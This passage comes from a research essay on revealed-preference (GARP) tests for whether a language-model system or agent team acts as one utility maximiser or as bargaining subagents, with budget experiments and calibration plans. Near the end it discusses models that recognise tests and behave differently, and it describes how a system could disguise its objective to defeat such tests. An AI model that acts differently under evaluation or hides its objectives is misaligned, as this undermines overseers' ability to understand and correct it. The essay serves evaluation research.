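| Linear pool | 8.5% | 8.5% | 83% | −0.70 |

Ana and Ben both gain from the logarithmic pool because it makes the outcome they both like more likely than either would alone. Both lose from the linear pool. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off.

With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling has the same limitation. The pooled probability of an outcome lies between the two subagents' probabilities, so the more confident subagent loses if both favour the same outcome, and both lose if they favour different outcomes. With three or more outcomes, all the subagents can gain, as Ana and Ben do, but some sets of subagents are so opposed that no weights benefit them all.

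A pool can leave both members better off than acting alone and still be Pareto inefficient. If Ana and Ben always chose pizza, each would have an average utility of −0.19, which is higher than under either pool. The logarithmic pool is inefficient because it gives every outcome some probability instead of always choosing the one with the highest weighted sum. An efficiency test should therefore allow for this randomness, for instance by using the network's most frequent choice.

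The theory also does not identify the subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution in which every outcome has positive probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents. With two equally weighted subagents, one can choose almost any distribution for the first and calculate the second from P². Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the subagents need not correspond to a circuit or persona inside the network.

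### Three goods and a budget that binds

A composite system might consist of agent A, which writes a literature review, and agent B, which builds a forecasting model. They share 600 credits to spend on web searches, code runs and reviews by a stronger model. These three services are the goods, and the credits charged per unit are the prices. Each service helps only the agent that uses it, so all three goods are private. A log records how much of each good each agent uses, so all the quantities are assignable.

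If both agents worked on one report, the services would be shared goods. The log would record which agent did the work but not which one valued it, so experimenters would have to use personalized prices instead.

Large price differences between models are realistic. *ZEBRA* (2026) describes a coding system with a dollar budget for four phases of work, in which a call to the reviewing model costs about 17 times as much as a call to the model used elsewhere. But the system's controller model only estimates how many tokens each phase needs and how critical the phase is. A separate procedure allocates the budget, so a GARP test on the spending would mostly test that procedure.

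Prices must also change enough for the budgets to cross, so that each round offers some bundles that the other rounds do not. For example, each of the three services could take a turn costing 10 credits per unit while the other two cost 1.

Even then, total purchases would be almost useless for rejecting a two-member model. Apart from ties, three rounds can reject it only if each bundle, at its own round's prices, cost more than the other two together would have. If the team divides the rest of its credits equally between the two cheap services, rejection requires it to spend more than 92 percent of its budget on the expensive service in all three rounds, which few systems would do. More rounds create more chances for a contradiction, but most of the test's power has to come from the logs.

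With complete logs of what each agent bought, the two-member test is whether each agent's purchases satisfy GARP. Random purchases over a few dozen budgets rarely satisfy it. A single network has no such logs, and without them almost any purchases would pass the test.

The total budget also has to bind. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) divided 10,000 tokens among components that proposed, executed and reviewed code. The two splits it reports as solving 14 of 15 tasks used only about 3,100 and 2,700 tokens on average, so the total did not constrain them, although the limits on individual components may have. Some systems may also stop early by design. *CODA* (2026) develops a training method that weighs the expected gain from more tokens against their cost. If a system values unspent credits, experimenters can count them as a fourth good with a price of 1.

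### Do models treat a budget as scarce?

A budget limit may affect a model's choices in a described problem but not in real work. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a sequence of 60 problems from eight families, three of which were common. A model could keep only three tools, each of which handled every later problem in its family, so the best strategy was to wait for a family's second appearance before committing a tool to it. The table shows how often models committed a tool at a family's first appearance.

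| | Choosing coloured balls | Writing code that need not be correct | Writing and running working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 39% | 100% |

Wang and Xu also varied the visible cost of a tool. This changed the choices in the abstract version but not in the one that required code. If a price does not affect what a system does, an economist can't learn about its preferences by changing the price.

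*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) found both overspending and underspending. On 72 tasks where cheap evidence was enough, all three models tested spent more when the budget was larger. On 115 tasks that required expensive research, GPT-5.4 rarely paid for it, even when the budget was large enough.

A team that ignores its budget can still satisfy GARP. Suppose it always makes up to 50 searches, then up to 50 code runs, then buys reviews until the credits run out. These purchases satisfy GARP because they fit a buyer who ranks the services in that order. Experimenters should therefore check separately whether the agents plan around the limit, for example by raising the price of a later code run and seeing whether they make fewer searches. Any change in the number of searches would show that the limit matters before the credits run out, but no change would not prove that the agents ignore the budget,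 since some preferences imply no adjustment.

### Collecting and testing the choices

A reasonable experiment might use 40 budgets and repeat each one 20 times in fresh conversations, so that the agents cannot copy their earlier answers. The instructions should stay the same, with only the prices and the budget changing. In a few rounds, the prices and the budget should all double. This leaves the affordable bundles unchanged, so a different choice indicates that the numbers themselves affect the agents.

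The experimenters should look at the repeated runs before averaging them. Suppose A spends 70 percent of its credits on searches, 10 percent on code runs and 20 percent on reviews, whatever the prices. B spends 10, 60 and 30 percent. The table shows three possible ways to spend 600 credits.

| Who controls the credits | Searches | Code runs | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controls all 600 | 420 | 60 | 120 |
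| B controls all 600 | 60 | 360 | 180 |
| Each controls 300 | 240 | 210 | 150 |

If a coin toss decides which agent gets all the credits, average purchases over many runs are exactly what the agents would buy with equal shares. The mixture is visible only in the individual runs, which show two distinct patterns.

To analyse the choices, the experimenters can draw one run from each budget to form a record of 40 observations, and repeat this to form many records. They then test each record in three steps:

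1. Test the total purchases for GARP and calculate Afriat's efficiency index. The Houtman–Maks index, which Krishnamurthy describes, adds the largest fraction of observations that satisfies GARP together. If dropping one round out of 40 removes every contradiction, an occasional mistake is a better explanation than a second member.
2. Run the mixed-integer test for two members, using the logs, and calculate bounds on each agent's share. To check the bounds, hide part of the logs and see whether the interval still contains what the agent really spent.
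3. Test for a situation-dependent dictatorship. In a team this test matters mainly when the logs are missing, since they show directly whether one agent took everything.

A test that allows more members is weaker, so passing it is not by itself evidence that the system has more members. The experimenters should subtract the pass rate of random choices from the observed pass rate, as in Selten's measure of predictive success. The random choices must follow the same procedure as the real ones, including the random assignment of purchases to agents if the test uses logs.

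They should also fit each model to 30 of the budgets and predict the other ten. Yamin, Tang and colleagues provide a useful precedent for the single-utility model in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a language model for its probabilities and its decision, then estimate the one cost function that best explains the decisions. A two-member model must also predict how the agents will divide the credits, because a division chosen after seeing the purchases would let it fit almost anything. If it predicts no better than one utility function on new budgets, the second member adds nothing useful, even if the original record violated GARP.

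### Calibrating on systems of known design

Before testing an unfamiliar system, experimenters should test several systems whose decision rules they chose themselves. They can start with simple programs, then move to language models with the same objectives. The table gives the expected test results for two private-good members with complete logs and no noise.

| How the system decides | GARP on total purchases | Two-member test | Repeated runs on one budget |
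|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed weighted sum of utilities | Passes | Passes | Same purchases |
| Efficient pair whose weights change with prices | May fail | Passes | Same purchases |
| Random draw of one agent to decide | Usually fails | Passes | Two patterns |
| Random purchases | Almost always fails | Almost always fails | No pattern |
| Two independent agents with separate budgets | Depends on the budgets | Passes | Same purchases |

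Including the independent agents is important because the radar simulations left them out, but the two-member test cannot distinguish them from an efficient pair.

Giving a language model a known utility function is harder than giving one to a program. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to check whether the model has the intended one. It uses 24 persona prompts, each with intended weights on a model's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and compares these with the weights inferred from the model's choices. Similarly, experimenters could let A and B spend alone before putting them in a team. If A's purchases violate GARP when it spends alone, its failure in the team is weak evidence about bargaining.

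### Changing influence but not objectives

The strongest test changes one component's influence while holding its objective and the budget fixed. This is an experimental version of a distribution factor, which economists usually have to find in divorce laws or marriage markets. For example, if the two agents negotiate how to divide credits and receive a small fallback allowance when they fail to agree, raising A's allowance should strengthen its bargaining position without changing its objective. The experimenters could also give A more votes in a tie-breaking procedure.

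With the tastes above, moving 60 credits from B to A raises spending on searches by 36 credits and lowers spending on code runs by 30 and on reviews by 6. Suppose extra votes move 60 credits this way and a higher fallback moves 120. Under the proportionality test that economists apply to households, the higher fallback should raise spending on searches by 72 credits and lower spending on code runs by 60 and on reviews by 12.

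Experimenters can run a stronger test on a team of agents. They can look up in the log how many credits each agent received, then give that agent the same amount alone at the same prices. Its purchases should match those it made in the team, apart from noise. The experimenters then can't choose a convenient weight after seeing the result, and the test works even if an agent's tastes vary with its budget.

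*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct control for language models that generate text together. The method combines the next-token predictions of models trained for different objectives, using any weights the experimenter chooses, without retraining the models. Experimenters would still have to check that a weight on the next token acts like a weight on the final purchases, because a small change early in a plan can alter everything that follows.

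The theory of subagents predicts different choice probabilities for a compromise (logarithmic pooling) and a mixture (linear pooling). In the restaurant example, both rules make sushi and steak equally likely when the subagents have equal weights. If Ana's weight rises to three quarters, sushi becomes four times as likely as steak under logarithmic pooling, but only about 2.6 times as likely under linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling also makes pizza more likely than it is under either subagent alone, which can never happen in a mixture. An analyst who knows both subagents' distributions can check these probabilities.

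In a single network, we know neither the components nor what an attempt to change their influence would do. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most of the language models they tested favoured equal splits in allocation games. Changing the wording or steering the model with a learned control vector shifted these choices. Such interventions might change the influence of a fair-minded subagent or the preferences of a single agent.

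Two interventions may pass the proportionality test even if they do not act on the balance between two members. They may instead both change the same parameter of a single utility function, such as its aversion to inequality. Small changes to that parameter would also change all purchases in fixed proportions.

### Preferences and behaviour that change during the test

The experiment assumes that each component's objective stays fixed from round to round. Even when an agent keeps one role throughout, as Andrews recommends, the same instructions can have different effects in different contexts. Components might also behave differently in a group than alone. NERDS, a research group, describes a study by Ariel Flint and colleagues in which the number of agents changed what a group of identical models settled on, sometimes to the opposite of what each would choose alone. Experimenters who find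 such an effect cannot use the purchases agents make alone to predict their objectives in the team.

Inefficient negotiation is easier to diagnose when the goods are private. If A and B first divide the credits and each then buys what suits it best, nothing is wasted. Bargaining over services directly can be wasteful, for instance if A ends up with code runs that it would rather trade for B's searches. Experimenters can compare the two procedures, and if they know A's and B's objectives, they can measure the loss directly, as Li and colleagues did. A GARP test may not detect a loss that is similar in every round, because consistently bad purchases can still fit some utility function.

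A system may also recognize that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models can often do this and that larger models are better at it. The effect on behaviour is less clear. Knecht and colleagues found little effect when reasoning models mentioned that they were being tested, but Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test.

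If recognizing a test changes a network's choices in only some rounds, those choices can look like the work of two dictators, one deciding in tests and the other in ordinary work. Experimenters could measure recognition separately in each round and check whether it predicts which dictator appears to decide. They should also place budget choices inside ordinary tasks, though this will not help if the system recognizes those too.

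A system can also conceal its objective deliberately. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar can hide its utility function from an observer who uses Afriat's inequalities. The radar changes its outputs so that its true utility function comes closer to failing the inequalities, while giving up as little performance as possible. In simulations he cites, small losses in performance hid the function substantially. A language-model system that had information about the test could in principle do the same, so failing the test would not prove that the system had no stable objective.

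### What the results would justify

If a single network's total purchases satisfy GARP, there is no reason to add subagents to the description. A team of two agents can also satisfy GARP, so we can infer little from the result about how they share control.

If total purchases violate GARP but the logs pass the two-member test, and random purchases usually fail that test, each agent in the team probably has fairly stable preferences over the services. A changing division of credits can then explain the inconsistency in the total. Evidence that the agents coordinate would still have to come from how credits are divided, for example if A gives up credits when B's work becomes more valuable and gets them back later.

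When the logs fail the test, they show which agent's purchases are inconsistent. The experimenters can then run that agent alone to find out whether the problem comes from the agent, its instructions or the negotiation. If repeated runs switch between agent A's usual purchases and agent B's, the team is taking turns instead of compromising.

If a single network passed the two-member test, that alone would be very weak evidence about how it makes decisions. If using two utility functions also improved predictions of its choices on new budgets, they would be justified as a compact description of its behaviour. The case that this behaviour reflects a particular compromise would be stronger if influence over it also followed the pattern predicted for known component distributions. But finding those distributions requires evidence from inside the network or from its training.
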